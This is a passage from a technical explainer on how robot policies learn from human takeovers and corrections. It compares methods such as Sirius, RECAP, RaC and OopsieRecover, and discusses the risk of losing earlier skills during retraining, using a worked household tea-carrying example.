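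Several robots may also need the operator at the same moment. If each needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more of three robots need it at once is less than 1%. With 20 robots, the chance is 26%. It will be higher if robots need help for the same reason, such as a bad update or a failed connection. The number of robots per operator therefore belongs among the approved conditions *C*, and the maker should test the robots with an operator who is as busy as she will be in practice.

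## What a robot learns from a correction

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording shows what the robot was doing, when she stepped in and what she did next, but not why. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying tea past an open laptop and the owner pushes the arm to one side. She may want the mug kept away from the laptop, herself or the edge of the table, or she may have knocked the arm by accident. Training on the push requires an assumption about why it happened, and a wrong assumption can change behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

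### Four readings of one takeover

Researchers mainly read a correction in one of four ways, and some methods combine them:

| Reading | What the robot takes from the push | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the person's action | In this position, move right | The action may be clumsy or suit only this position |
| Treat the preceding actions as bad | The last second or so of movement was a mistake | Some of that movement was harmless |
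| Prefer the corrected path to the original | Going round the laptop is better than going over it | The corrected path may still be poor |
| Revise the estimate of what the person wants | Keep further away from laptops | She may have had another reason |

HG-DAgger copies the person's actions, but *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people correct robots less well than they demonstrate tasks, which weakens the case for copying corrections. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, and the researchers scored each action by how much it should help the robot succeed. People's actions during takeovers scored worse than their actions in ordinary demonstrations. People also sometimes used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side.

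Q-OIL therefore uses corrections mainly as suggestions. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and adds a bonus that encourages the policy to try the person's actions. The bonus's influence fades as takeovers become rarer. Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10–50% higher success than with competing methods. However, their scores measure progress towards finishing the task, so an operator who rightly slows the arm near a child might score badly.

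### From a push to new weights

A conventional arm that works near people yields to a push like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the path is wrong, she has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead use the push to revise the robot's estimate of what she wants. Their robot plans its path by minimising a cost, instead of copying demonstrations with a neural network:

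cost of path ξ = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of features, which are measured properties of the path such as its height above the table. θ lists the weight of each feature in the total cost. It contains only a few weights, whereas a VLA has millions or more.

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Turn the push into a path.** The program bends the original path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push. It spreads the change smoothly along the path and keeps the two ends fixed. The result is the corrected path, ξ_H.
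2. **Assume that the push had a purpose.** The person is more likely to choose a corrected path that has a low cost under her own weights. She is less likely to choose one far from the original, because pushing takes effort. After an approximation, the probability of her choice is proportional to exp(−θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²), where λ sets how much effort matters.
3. **Assume that the old weights are roughly right.** The program gives new weights a bell-shaped probability centred on the old ones, with variance α.
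4. **Find the most probable weights.** The effort term doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out. The program has to minimise θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] + ‖θ − θ_old‖²/2α. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ_new = θ_old − α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

This version of the rule uses costs, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. The 2017 paper derives the rule with rewards, so it has a plus sign where this version has a minus sign.

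Suppose the kitchen robot has two features, height above the table and closeness to a person, and α is 1. The owner thinks the arm is carrying the cup too high, so she pushes it down. She is sitting beside it, and her push also brings the cup a little towards her:

| Feature | Change caused by the push | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Closeness to a person | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

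The robot now avoids height, as she intended, but her push also unintentionally lowered the penalty per unit of closeness from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose that later in the run a detour would reduce closeness by 0.4 but add a penalty of 0.15 for the longer path. Before the push, the robot would have taken the detour, because the reduced closeness would have lowered the penalty by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Now it lowers the penalty by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the robot takes the direct path past the person.

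Three such pushes would reduce the closeness weight to −0.1, and the robot would then choose paths closer to people. The formula does not prevent this. The maker could restrict each weight to a range it has tested, and should enforce the one-metre limit separately so that no push can weaken it.

The robot replans as soon as a correction changes the weights, so the rest of the run may use settings nobody has tested. The check between collecting data and releasing a new version comes too late for anyone to approve the change before the robot acts on it.

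Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop, and participants pushed it towards a path that the researchers had shown them. The learning arm needed less force and less time in contact than an arm that yielded to pushes without learning from them, and it followed the intended path more closely. Participants rated how well each arm understood what they wanted, giving the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 and the other arm 1.7.

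However, participants did not find the robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". Each task also had only one adjustable weight, so the study could not show how often a push changes the wrong weight.

### One feature at a time

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce this side effect in *Physical Interaction as Communication* by assuming that a person means to correct only one feature at a time. The program changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example above, the height weight still rises to 0.3, but the closeness weight stays at 0.5.

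The rule works only if the intended change is the largest. If the owner's push had lowered the cup by 0.3 but brought it 0.4 closer, the program would have cut the closeness weight to 0.1 and learned nothing about height. The scale of each feature matters too. If the maker measured height in metres and closeness in centimetres, closeness would nearly always show the larger change. Losey and colleagues therefore scaled their features to be equally sensitive.

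One simulation modelled a person who tends to pull the cup towards her body while lowering it. She had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two update rules performed equally well when the simulated person made perfect corrections.

A second study, with twelve people and a real arm, had mixed results. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height needed correcting, this method preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with this method, and participants thought it misunderstood them less often.

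But the study found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed, and the robot's actual paths were about equally good overall. Participants knew which features the robot could learn and which rule it was using, but an owner at home may know neither. The one-feature rule therefore seems useful for limiting accidental learning, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular safety weight will stay unchanged.

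### When no feature fits

Both rules assume that the robot's list of features includes the person's reason for the correction. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that measures height above the table but not distance from people. A person pushes the arm away from herself and happens to lower it slightly. The robot can measure only the change in height, so it learns to stay closer to the table and may keep passing too close to her.

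Bobu and colleagues try to detect such cases by asking whether the push was an efficient way to cause the change that the robot measured. They calculate

β = *k* / 2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)

where *u* is the person's push, *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the same way, and *k* is the number of directions in which she can push. For simplicity, suppose a push is a force in three directions, so *k* = 3, and the arm moved down as far as a 3-newton push straight down would have moved it. If the owner pushed with 3.2 newtons, almost straight down, β is about 1.2. If she pushed with 10 newtons, mostly sideways, β is about 0.016, because most of her effort did nothing to lower the arm. The second push was probably about something else.

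The program converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a known feature. The program makes nearly the full update to the weights when this probability is high, and almost no update when it is close to zero.

To test the score β, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to push an arm once per run to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of its cup. They then recalculated β with different features missing from the robot's list. Pushes that corrected a feature on the list scored significantly higher than the others, which mostly scored close to zero. Those other pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, so the simple rule would have learned something false from them. They also report that the method reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a working arm.

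The score can miss a problem when a push happens to match a known feature. Suppose the owner pushes the mug straight down to keep steam away from a smoke detector. This is also the most efficient way to reduce height above the table, so β is high even though her reason isn't among the known features. Carrying the mug lower over the same table may do no harm, but the robot would also carry tea low over a toddler sitting on the floor.

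Ignoring a correction can also be dangerous. If the owner pushes a hot mug away from her face and the program finds no explanation for the push, leaving the weights unchanged lets the arm return to its old path. A safer response to a low score would be to stop, hold the mug level and ask her what was wrong.

Adding more features isn't enough, because each one also has to work in unfamiliar surroundings. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) gives the example of a person who pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop. If the robot's distance feature fails for that arrangement of objects, the robot attributes the push to the wrong feature, just as it would if the right one were missing. VLAs usually have no list of features for the maker to inspect. To find out what a VLA learned from the laptop correction, the maker has to move the laptop, remove it or replace it with a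 book, and watch what the robot does.

### What silence and timing show

People watch robots for much longer than they correct them, so a method that could learn from the uncorrected stretches would have far more data. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer et al., 2020) treats the absence of a takeover as acceptance. If *B* is the highest cost the person will tolerate, the robot's behaviour has a cost of at most *B* while she leaves it alone and more than *B* when she takes over. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as dividing the robot's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

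If the program treats every step before a takeover as acceptable, a takeover at step 120 of a run gives it more than a hundred examples of acceptable behaviour. But if the remote operator needs a second to notice the problem and take over, the last ten of those steps may already have been dangerous. The program can label a short period before each takeover as bad, but the length of that period is a guess. If it is too short, the program accepts dangerous actions, and if it is too long, the program rejects harmless ones.

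A lack of correction is also weak evidence of safety if the operator wasn't looking. Suppose that 10% of situations are dangerous, and that an attentive operator doesn't intervene in 16% of these or in 84% of safe ones. If she doesn't intervene, the estimated probability of danger falls from 10% to about 2%. If she is looking at another robot half the time, it falls only to about 6.5%. The program would need data on where she was looking to distinguish these cases.

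Teegavarapu and colleagues found another reason for caution in data from eight participants. The robot's individual actions were almost equally good whether or not someone took over, but takeovers tended to follow a period in which the robot had stopped making progress. Many simulated supervisors instead take over as soon as the robot chooses a sufficiently bad action. A simulated supervisor based on the pattern in the participants' takeovers ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people did, although the researchers had tuned it on human data.

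If home users behave the same way, they may interrupt a robot that is stuck at the edge of the table but let it rush past a child while carrying a mug of hot tea, because it is making progress on its task. The participants were supervising a simulation, where nobody could be hurt, so people may be quicker to stop a real robot. Until someone has measured this, a lack of corrections is better evidence that the robot was making progress than that it was safe.

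MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models the decision to step in as a matter of probability. As Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) describe it in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do. The larger the advantage of her choice, the more likely she is to take over. In the version that they adapted for their own comparison,

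probability of takeover = *N*((*V*ₕ − *V*ᵣ − *c*)/σ)

where *V*ₕ is the value of her preferred behaviour, *V*ᵣ is the value she expects from the robot, *c* is the advantage at which she takes over half the time, σ measures how inconsistent she is, and *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. With *c* = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, an advantage of 0.5 gives an 84% chance of a takeover, and an advantage of 0.1 gives 16%. The person's expectations therefore affect what her silence means. An owner who expects the robot to slow down before it reaches her may leave it alone until too late.

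Wang and Fitzgerald turn corrections into comparisons. They assume that the path the person takes after taking over is better than the one the robot had planned. For the period before the takeover, they assume either that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse or that it improved for a while and then got worse. They tested these assumptions on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparisons from after the takeover were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the arm to go, while those from before it were good for predicting when the person would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people who had contributed no training data.

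Timing is less useful for finding exact limits. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a network to predict the moment of takeover from seven properties of the robot's motion, including its distance from the goal and how directly it was moving there. Knowing the moment helped them infer the goal from the first movement of a correction, but it added little when they tried to learn precise constraints on the task. The maker of the kitchen robot needs such constraints, including how far from a person the mug must stay. An earlier study by the same group found that people tend to intervene sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. People may therefore respond differently to the same movement after an update makes the robot look more skilled.

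### Go back, then continue

Most methods that copy corrections record the person carrying on from wherever the robot went wrong. This can be hard to learn, because the policy has little other data from such positions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, give operators two rules:

1. **Recover, then correct.** The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar situation from earlier in the task, then completes the current step from there.
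2. **End the run after the takeover.** The robot doesn't go on to later steps, so the data don't include situations that arise only because a person and a policy have shared the work.

If the gripper closes beside a cup, for example, an ordinary correction might push the cup sideways into the fingers. Under RaC, the operator opens the gripper, lifts it back above the cup and grasps again. Opening and lifting the gripper undoes progress, so a program that copied only efficient actions might discard those steps. Hu and colleagues want the policy to learn them because the robot can try again from many positions, while few positions count as success. Going back is therefore often easier to learn than rescuing a bad attempt.

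If a robot can recover from a failed attempt, retries can make up for an unreliable skill. When each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot always recovers in between, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 94% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box) and on a simulated assembly task. They report that it outperformed the previous best methods with a tenth of the data and collection time. With the same amount of data, policies trained with RaC also learned more than those trained on full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections, and their success rate rose with the number of recovery movements they made. Ordinary recordings may contain few such movements. Hu and colleagues found them in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of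 robot demonstrations.

These are good results for tasks in which the robot can undo a mistake, for example by picking up a dropped plastic cup. It can't undo a mistake such as spilling tea, and each retry repeats the risk. If each attempt to hand over the mug has a 1% chance of scalding someone, three attempts have almost a 3% chance, even if they make the handover much more likely to succeed. The maker should therefore decide which mistakes the robot may retry after and where its arm can safely return. For example, lifting the gripper is sensible above an empty table but could tip a mug that someone is already holding.

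### Corrections in words

Speech can supply the reason for a push. If the owner moves the arm and says, "Keep the tea away from the laptop," the robot no longer has to guess whether she meant the table edge. But her instruction doesn't specify how far away or for how long, and the robot still has to recognise the laptop.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, combine the two kinds of information. When a VLA makes a mistake, a person takes over, corrects it and describes the correction. The system then turns this into a rule:

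1. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, identifies the relevant objects, such as a mug and a coffee machine. The system tracks their shapes and positions in three dimensions.
2. The model proposes a cost that applies only under a stated condition. For example, tilting the mug might cost something only while the robot is setting it down.
3. The system sets the threshold for the rule to the lowest score in the moments before the recorded takeovers.
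4. It checks that the rule gives a higher cost to what the robot did before the takeover than to what the person did. It also checks that the rule would have been triggered before each takeover. If either check fails, the model revises the rule.

When the rule applies in a later run, the vision-language-action (VLA) model proposes several short movement sequences. The system predicts where each sequence would move the objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

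In simulation, Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections for each of three tasks. Training the VLA to copy the corrections helped when the robot started exactly as it had during a correction, but not when objects had moved or the scene was unfamiliar. OopsieRecover did better than the other methods in both cases. After eight corrections, it successfully placed a mug in a coffee machine in 84% of 25 new arrangements. Copying succeeded in 28%, though the paper is inconsistent about how many corrections it used. On a real robot, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61% of task stages, compared with 35% for the next best method.

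A further test came closer to measuring safety. After the system had received one correction about avoiding the machine's steam handle, an operator deliberately steered the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The system detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. However, ten successes don't rule out a failure rate of up to 26%, and the test covered only the kind of mistake already described in the correction.

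Verbal corrections may be less useful without a demonstration. Bahety and colleagues also tested OLAF, which has a language model use the person's words to choose better actions for the moments before a takeover, then retrains the policy on those actions. OLAF generally did worse than copying the person's movements because the language model often chose inaccurate actions.

OopsieRecover's rules can describe only where things are and how they move. Bahety and colleagues say the rules don't explicitly represent contact forces or physical properties that the robot can't observe. A rule could keep every mug away from faces, but it couldn't apply only to hot ones unless there was a visible sign of their temperature. The system may also find no safe movement among those the VLA proposes. If the model runs out of attempts to revise a rule, the system keeps the last version even though it has failed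 a check. For a rule about hot drinks, the maker should reject that version and have a person review it.

The VLA's weights don't change, but the stored rules are part of the robot's version, like any other memory that affects its actions. Someone who corrects the robot aloud in the kitchen can therefore create a version that nobody has tested.

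## Periodic retraining and the loss of earlier skills

Retraining, unlike storing rules as OopsieRecover does, changes the policy's weights, so it can damage skills it wasn't meant to change. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose the kitchen robot's maker retrains the policy every week. It has not approved the tea task, so its operators practise that in a laboratory, with cold water in the mug. By Sunday the maker has 500 recordings of 200 steps each:

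- 60 demonstrations, half of them with cups and half with tea
- 300 cup runs from homes, in which nobody took over
- 140 tea trials from the laboratory, each with at least one takeover and 150 takeovers in all

The maker has to make several decisions before these recordings become a new policy, and each can damage the robot's ability to carry cups:

| Step | What the maker decides | How cup carrying can suffer |
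|---|---|---|
| Select | Which recordings to use | A filter for finished tasks removes runs in which the robot stopped for someone |
| Label | Which movements count as good | Waiting for a person looks like wasted time |
| Weight | How much each recording counts | Takeovers from the tea trials crowd out the cups |
| Mix | How much old data to keep | The maker deletes uneventful cup runs to save space |
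| Train | Which weights to start from, and which may change | Tea training overwrites weights that cups also need |
| Release | Which trained version to send out | A higher average hides a lower score for cups |

### How one skill overwrites another

A policy with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can show the problem. Suppose its error is (*w*₁ − 1)² when carrying cups and (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 3)² when carrying tea. The approved policy has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, so its error is 0 for cups and 4 for tea.

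If the maker now trains on tea alone, both weights move by the same amount, because both affect the tea error equally. Training ends at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, where the tea error is zero but the cup error has risen from 0 to 1. The weights *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2 would have made both errors zero, but both pairs of weights fit the tea recordings equally well, so training on tea alone did not favor the pair that also works for cups.

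Replay, which means mixing old recordings into the new training data, fixes this. Once the data include some cups, only *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2 bring the total error to zero. Freezing *w*₁ and training only *w*₂ gives the same weights. Neither method works if the policy has too few weights. A policy with a single weight that should be 1 for cups and 3 for tea would settle at 2 on an equal mixture, which is wrong for both.

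Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can say in advance which ones a skill depends on. The maker can still choose the training data and which weights to update.

### Working while the next policy trains

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system in which a robot works under human supervision while a computer trains its next policy. It begins with 30 to 80 demonstrations, which train the first policy. After that, two things happen at once in every round:

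1. **The robot works with its current policy.** An operator watches all the time and takes over when the robot makes a mistake or seems about to.
2. **The computer trains the next policy.** It uses all the recordings from earlier rounds.

At the end of the round, the new recordings join the old ones and the robot receives the new policy.

This saves time, but the operator is always correcting an older policy than the one in training. If she spends Friday correcting a poor grip, the policy that finishes training that night may already grip well. It may also have new faults, which nobody will see until the robot starts using it.

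The training data also contain only runs that ended in success, because the operator rescued every run that was going wrong. Training only on successes is reasonable for fitting gears together. In a kitchen, though, keeping only runs that finished the task would discard those in which the robot correctly stopped for a toddler in its way, leaving the next policy fewer examples of stopping.

A maker may also want to select recordings by operator. In the journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) asked twelve students to teach a simulated robot to fit a square nut onto a column. Each student gave 50 demonstrations and supervised 150 further runs. Policies trained on one student's demonstrations succeeded in 14.0% to 42.9% of trials. Adding the supervised runs raised the range to 44.8% to 72.7%. The worst policy trained with the supervised runs did better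 than the best policy trained without them, although it had learned from four times as many runs.

The students took control for between 19% and 57% of the steps. Data from the most successful group of students produced a better policy than an equally large mixture from all twelve. This supports choosing operators carefully, but Liu and colleagues ranked the students by how often their policies completed the task. Like Q-OIL's scores, that ranking could penalise a cautious operator. Dropping all of one household's data would also remove the only recordings of its glossy worktop.

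### Giving takeovers more weight

Sirius divides the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, human takeovers, the robot's actions just before a takeover, and its other actions. It then gives each class *c* the weight

*w*(*c*) = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the class's share of the recordings and *P*\*(*c*) is the share it should have in training. Takeovers always get half of the training. Demonstrations keep their original share, the robot's actions just before a takeover get nothing, and its other actions get what remains. Liu and colleagues measured an average reaction time of two seconds for their operator, or about 15 robot actions, so Sirius ignores the last 15 actions before each takeover.

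At the kitchen robot's ten commands a second, two seconds are 20 steps. If the operators controlled the mug for 5,000 steps in all, Sirius would treat the week's 100,000 steps like this:

| Class | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12% | 12% | 1 |
| Human takeovers | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Just before a takeover | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 80% | 38% | 0.475 |

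All the takeovers come from the tea trials, so the cups' share of training falls from 66% to 34.5%, even though the maker hasn't deleted any cup recordings. This could not happen in the Sirius experiments, because each policy had only one task. A maker that trains one network on several tasks could calculate the weights separately for each task and then keep each task's share fixed.

On two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that policies did best when takeovers made up half of the training. They suggest a smaller share makes too little use of the takeovers, while a larger one leaves too little variety. Success also fell when they removed the special treatment of demonstrations, takeovers or the actions before takeovers.

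### Results over three rounds

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, the nut task and hanging up a tool, and on two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each of the three rounds ended when the operator had contributed a third as many steps as the original demonstrations contained. The policies' success rate without help rose steadily over the rounds. After the third, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues reported that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm.

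The share of steps under human control fell over the same rounds. In gear insertion, the operator took over often during ten consecutive runs with the first policy, but hardly at all during ten runs after the third round. In the nut task, takeovers also became shorter and less frequent. With the operator's help, the robot completed the task every time.

The lead on the real arm is less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained each method once, saved five versions of the policy, gave each version five trials and then tested the most promising one in 32 trials. With 29 successes in 32 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 97%. In simulation, they averaged the three best versions from each training run, so a typical version would have done worse.

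Human control may have fallen because the robot improved or because the operator grew used to its habits. Only one person supervised each task, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The operator also had to watch constantly, and the measure of human control doesn't include that work.

### Deleting recordings

Every round adds recordings, which makes training slower. After three rounds, Liu and colleagues had more than 3,000 runs of the nut task and more than 1,600 of the tool task. They tried keeping only 500 of each, or about 15% of the nut runs and 30% of the tool runs. They compared five rules for which runs to delete first: those with the fewest takeovers, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or a random selection.

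Only the first rule did as well as keeping everything, and it sometimes did better. It also halved the training needed to reach a 90% success rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that runs with many takeovers cover a wider range of situations, while runs without any are much alike. The result comes from two simulated tasks, and the 15% applies to only one of them.

The rule removes repetition when each policy handles one task, but it could remove a whole skill from a shared policy. If the kitchen robot's maker had room for only 200 recordings and kept all 60 demonstrations, the rule would keep the 140 tea trials and delete all 300 cup runs. The maker would want the next policy to learn from those cup runs because the robot did nothing wrong in them.

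The maker could avoid this by reserving part of the memory for each approved task and another part for rare events, such as stopping for a child, then applying the Sirius rule within each part. The recordings should also cover every object and room that the approval covers, since 50 nearly identical cup runs would protect the skill in only one kitchen.

### Learning from good and bad attempts

Sirius discards the actions that led to a takeover, but RECAP, a method described in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), learns from them. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP to improve a VLA with demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's unaided runs.

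RECAP first trains a second network to look at the camera images and the instruction and predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. A run that ends in failure counts as if it had a very large number of steps left. The program then asks whether the robot made more or less progress than expected over the next 50 steps:

advantage = predicted steps left now − predicted steps left later − 50

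If the prediction falls from 300 steps to 230, the advantage is +20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If it falls only to 270, the advantage is −20. The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered that share to about 10%.

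The VLA then trains on all the recordings, with the label as extra text. It learns which movements go with "positive" and which with "negative". When the robot works, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that went well. Bad attempts can therefore help training without the robot copying them.

RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever its advantage. Q-OIL found that people correct less well than they demonstrate, which suggests that this labeling will sometimes teach the robot a clumsy correction. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators vary in quality and that taking over disrupts the run. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and the robot's unaided runs to refine details such as speed.

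The labels reward success and speed, so they can wrongly penalise caution. Suppose the second network predicts that the kitchen robot needs another 100 steps, and then a child walks in front of it. The robot waits 50 steps for the child to leave, after which the prediction is still 100. The advantage is −50, so the wait would be labelled as bad. If the second network had been trained on enough such waits, it might have predicted 150 steps as soon as the child appeared, and the advantage would have been zero. A safety behaviour that rarely appears in the data is therefore more likely to get the wrong label. The maker could label such stops as positive by hand, as RECAP already does for corrections.

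### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP with a two-armed robot on four main tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Runs collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided runs in each of two rounds | Successful folds per hour rose by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Successful folds per hour more than doubled |
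| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Successful drinks per hour more than doubled |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Successful boxes per hour doubled in the second round |

The model failed about half as often on varied laundry and espresso as it had after training on demonstrations alone. Success rates exceeded 90% for every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

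These are strong results for difficult tasks, but progress was uneven. After the first round of box assembly, the robot's success rate rose but the number of successful boxes per hour fell. Only the second round improved both. A manufacturer that released a policy after every round would have shipped a slower robot after the first, and might not have noticed if it had checked only the success rate.

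Amin and colleagues also used RECAP to fix a robot that often folded T-shirts with the collar in the wrong position. They placed an orange shirt flat on the table in a way that usually caused the mistake. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. They conclude that the method needed no human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same experiment. The test also used only one shirt in one starting position, so it doesn't show whether the robot became worse at folding anything else.

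### Starting each round from the same place

A maker can continue training from the latest policy, or go back to an earlier set of weights and train again on all the data. RECAP takes the second approach. In every round, both the VLA and the network that predicts progress start from their pretrained weights and train on all the recordings collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues say this helped to avoid drift over several rounds, though they think continuing from the latest model may also work. They report no experiment comparing the two. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues keep the same procedure in the later conference version, *π\*0.6*, and again give practical experience as the reason.

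Restarting makes it easier to recover from a bad batch of recordings. If the batch damages one week's policy, the maker can remove it, and the damage won't be in the next policy's starting weights. If training continues from the damaged policy, removing the batch may come too late, as with Tau's deleted videos.

However, the pretrained model has only general training on objects and movements, while the approved policy π₁ has also been trained on cups. If the maker restarts from the pretrained weights, the new policy has to learn cup carrying again, so the maker must have kept good cup recordings. If the maker starts from π₁ instead, the new policy already has the skill, but training on tea can overwrite it.

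RECAP avoids much of this problem by training a separate specialist for each task. Training the espresso specialist can't make the laundry specialist worse, because they don't share weights after pretraining. But each specialist may lose other abilities that the pretrained model had. Amin and colleagues tested each one only on its own task, so their results don't show how much it lost. A kitchen robot with separate specialists would also need a reliable way to choose between them, because the cup policy might carry a mug of tea as fast as an empty cup.

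A maker can produce new policies much faster than it can test them. Amin and colleagues report that a training round took an average of about 200 processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 20 to 520. Eight such chips could finish an average round in 25 hours, but bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 500 robot-hours of failure-free runs.

### Adding a module to a frozen policy

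The maker could also leave the approved policy's weights as they are and train something small beside them. Amin and colleagues describe several versions of this idea in earlier work. One is a residual policy, a separate network that adds a correction to each movement:

*a* = π₁(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

Here π₁ is the frozen policy and *r* is the new module. Other methods choose or adjust movements that the frozen policy proposes, as OopsieRecover does. Others alter the random noise from which a diffusion policy makes a movement, or retrain only the part of the network that outputs movements. Retraining that part changes some of the policy's weights, so skills that use them can still get worse.

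Freezing π₁ preserves its weights but not necessarily the robot's behaviour. A module trained only on tea trials may still produce output when the robot holds a cup. An unwanted sideways movement of 1 centimetre per second adds up to 20 centimetres over a 20-second run, unless π₁ corrects for it. The arm may then also enter positions that π₁ never reached during its own tests.

A gate can prevent this by switching the module on only when it is needed:

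*a* = π₁(*x*) + *g*(*x*) *r*(*x*)

When *g*(*x*) = 0, the robot receives exactly the command the approved policy would have sent. The wrist sensor could set the gate, for example by keeping it closed for anything under 50 grams. A learned gate that recognises mugs in camera images would be more flexible, but it could mistake a cup for a mug.

The gate also makes part of the testing easier. The maker can run the new software on the 300 recorded cup runs and check whether the gate ever opens. As long as it stays closed, the robot would have acted as it did before, so the recordings are still a fair sample of what it would meet. If the gate stays closed in all 300 runs, then by the same bound as for clean runs, it should open in at most about 1% of similar runs, with 95% confidence. The maker can't use this shortcut after retraining the whole network, because the new policy may move differently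 from the first step onward and reach situations the recordings don't contain.

A module that makes small corrections may be enough to get the robot to lower a mug more gently, but not to teach it a new task with a different order of steps. If the maker adds a module every week, the modules' corrections may also interfere with each other. Two modules that each add 10 centimetres per second in the same direction could together make the arm move 20 centimetres per second faster, so the speed limit has to apply to the final command.

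Amin and colleagues trained the whole VLA and found that RECAP produced more successful folds per hour than two other training methods on the same data. The methods also differed in how the model learned from rewards. The comparisons don't show whether training a small module would have improved folding as much or preserved other skills better.

### Why forgetting tests can disagree

When a robot learns tasks in sequence, one experiment can find severe forgetting and another hardly any. One reason is that the experiments may use different models. A large pretrained VLA has many more weights than a small policy trained from scratch, and its pretraining may already have given it features that cups and mugs share. It may therefore be able to learn the tea task with small changes that leave cup carrying almost intact. This is a reason to expect less forgetting, but as the two-weight example shows,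 training can lose a skill even when the model has room for both.

How much a robot forgets also depends on its training data. Simulated tasks often use the same arm, table and camera, so practising one can help to maintain another. Recordings from real homes differ in lighting, furniture and operators' habits. If the tea recordings all come from a bright laboratory and the cup recordings from dim kitchens, training on tea could also make the robot worse at seeing in dim light. A result from one simulated kitchen may therefore underestimate how much a robot would forget in homes.

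Even a small amount of replay can change the result. If 2% of training examples come from old tasks and each batch has 64 examples, about a quarter of the batches contain no old examples, but 10,000 batches still contain about 12,800. That may be enough to maintain a skill if the examples cover it well, but it won't maintain a response that never appears among them. An experiment with no replay measures how much a model forgets when it trains without any old examples, which can be useful to know even if it would be unwise to train a robot that way.

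The choice of metric can hide a loss. Suppose a week's training changes the kitchen robot's success rates as follows:

| | Cups | Tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98% | 20% | 59% |
| After | 90% | 80% | 85% |

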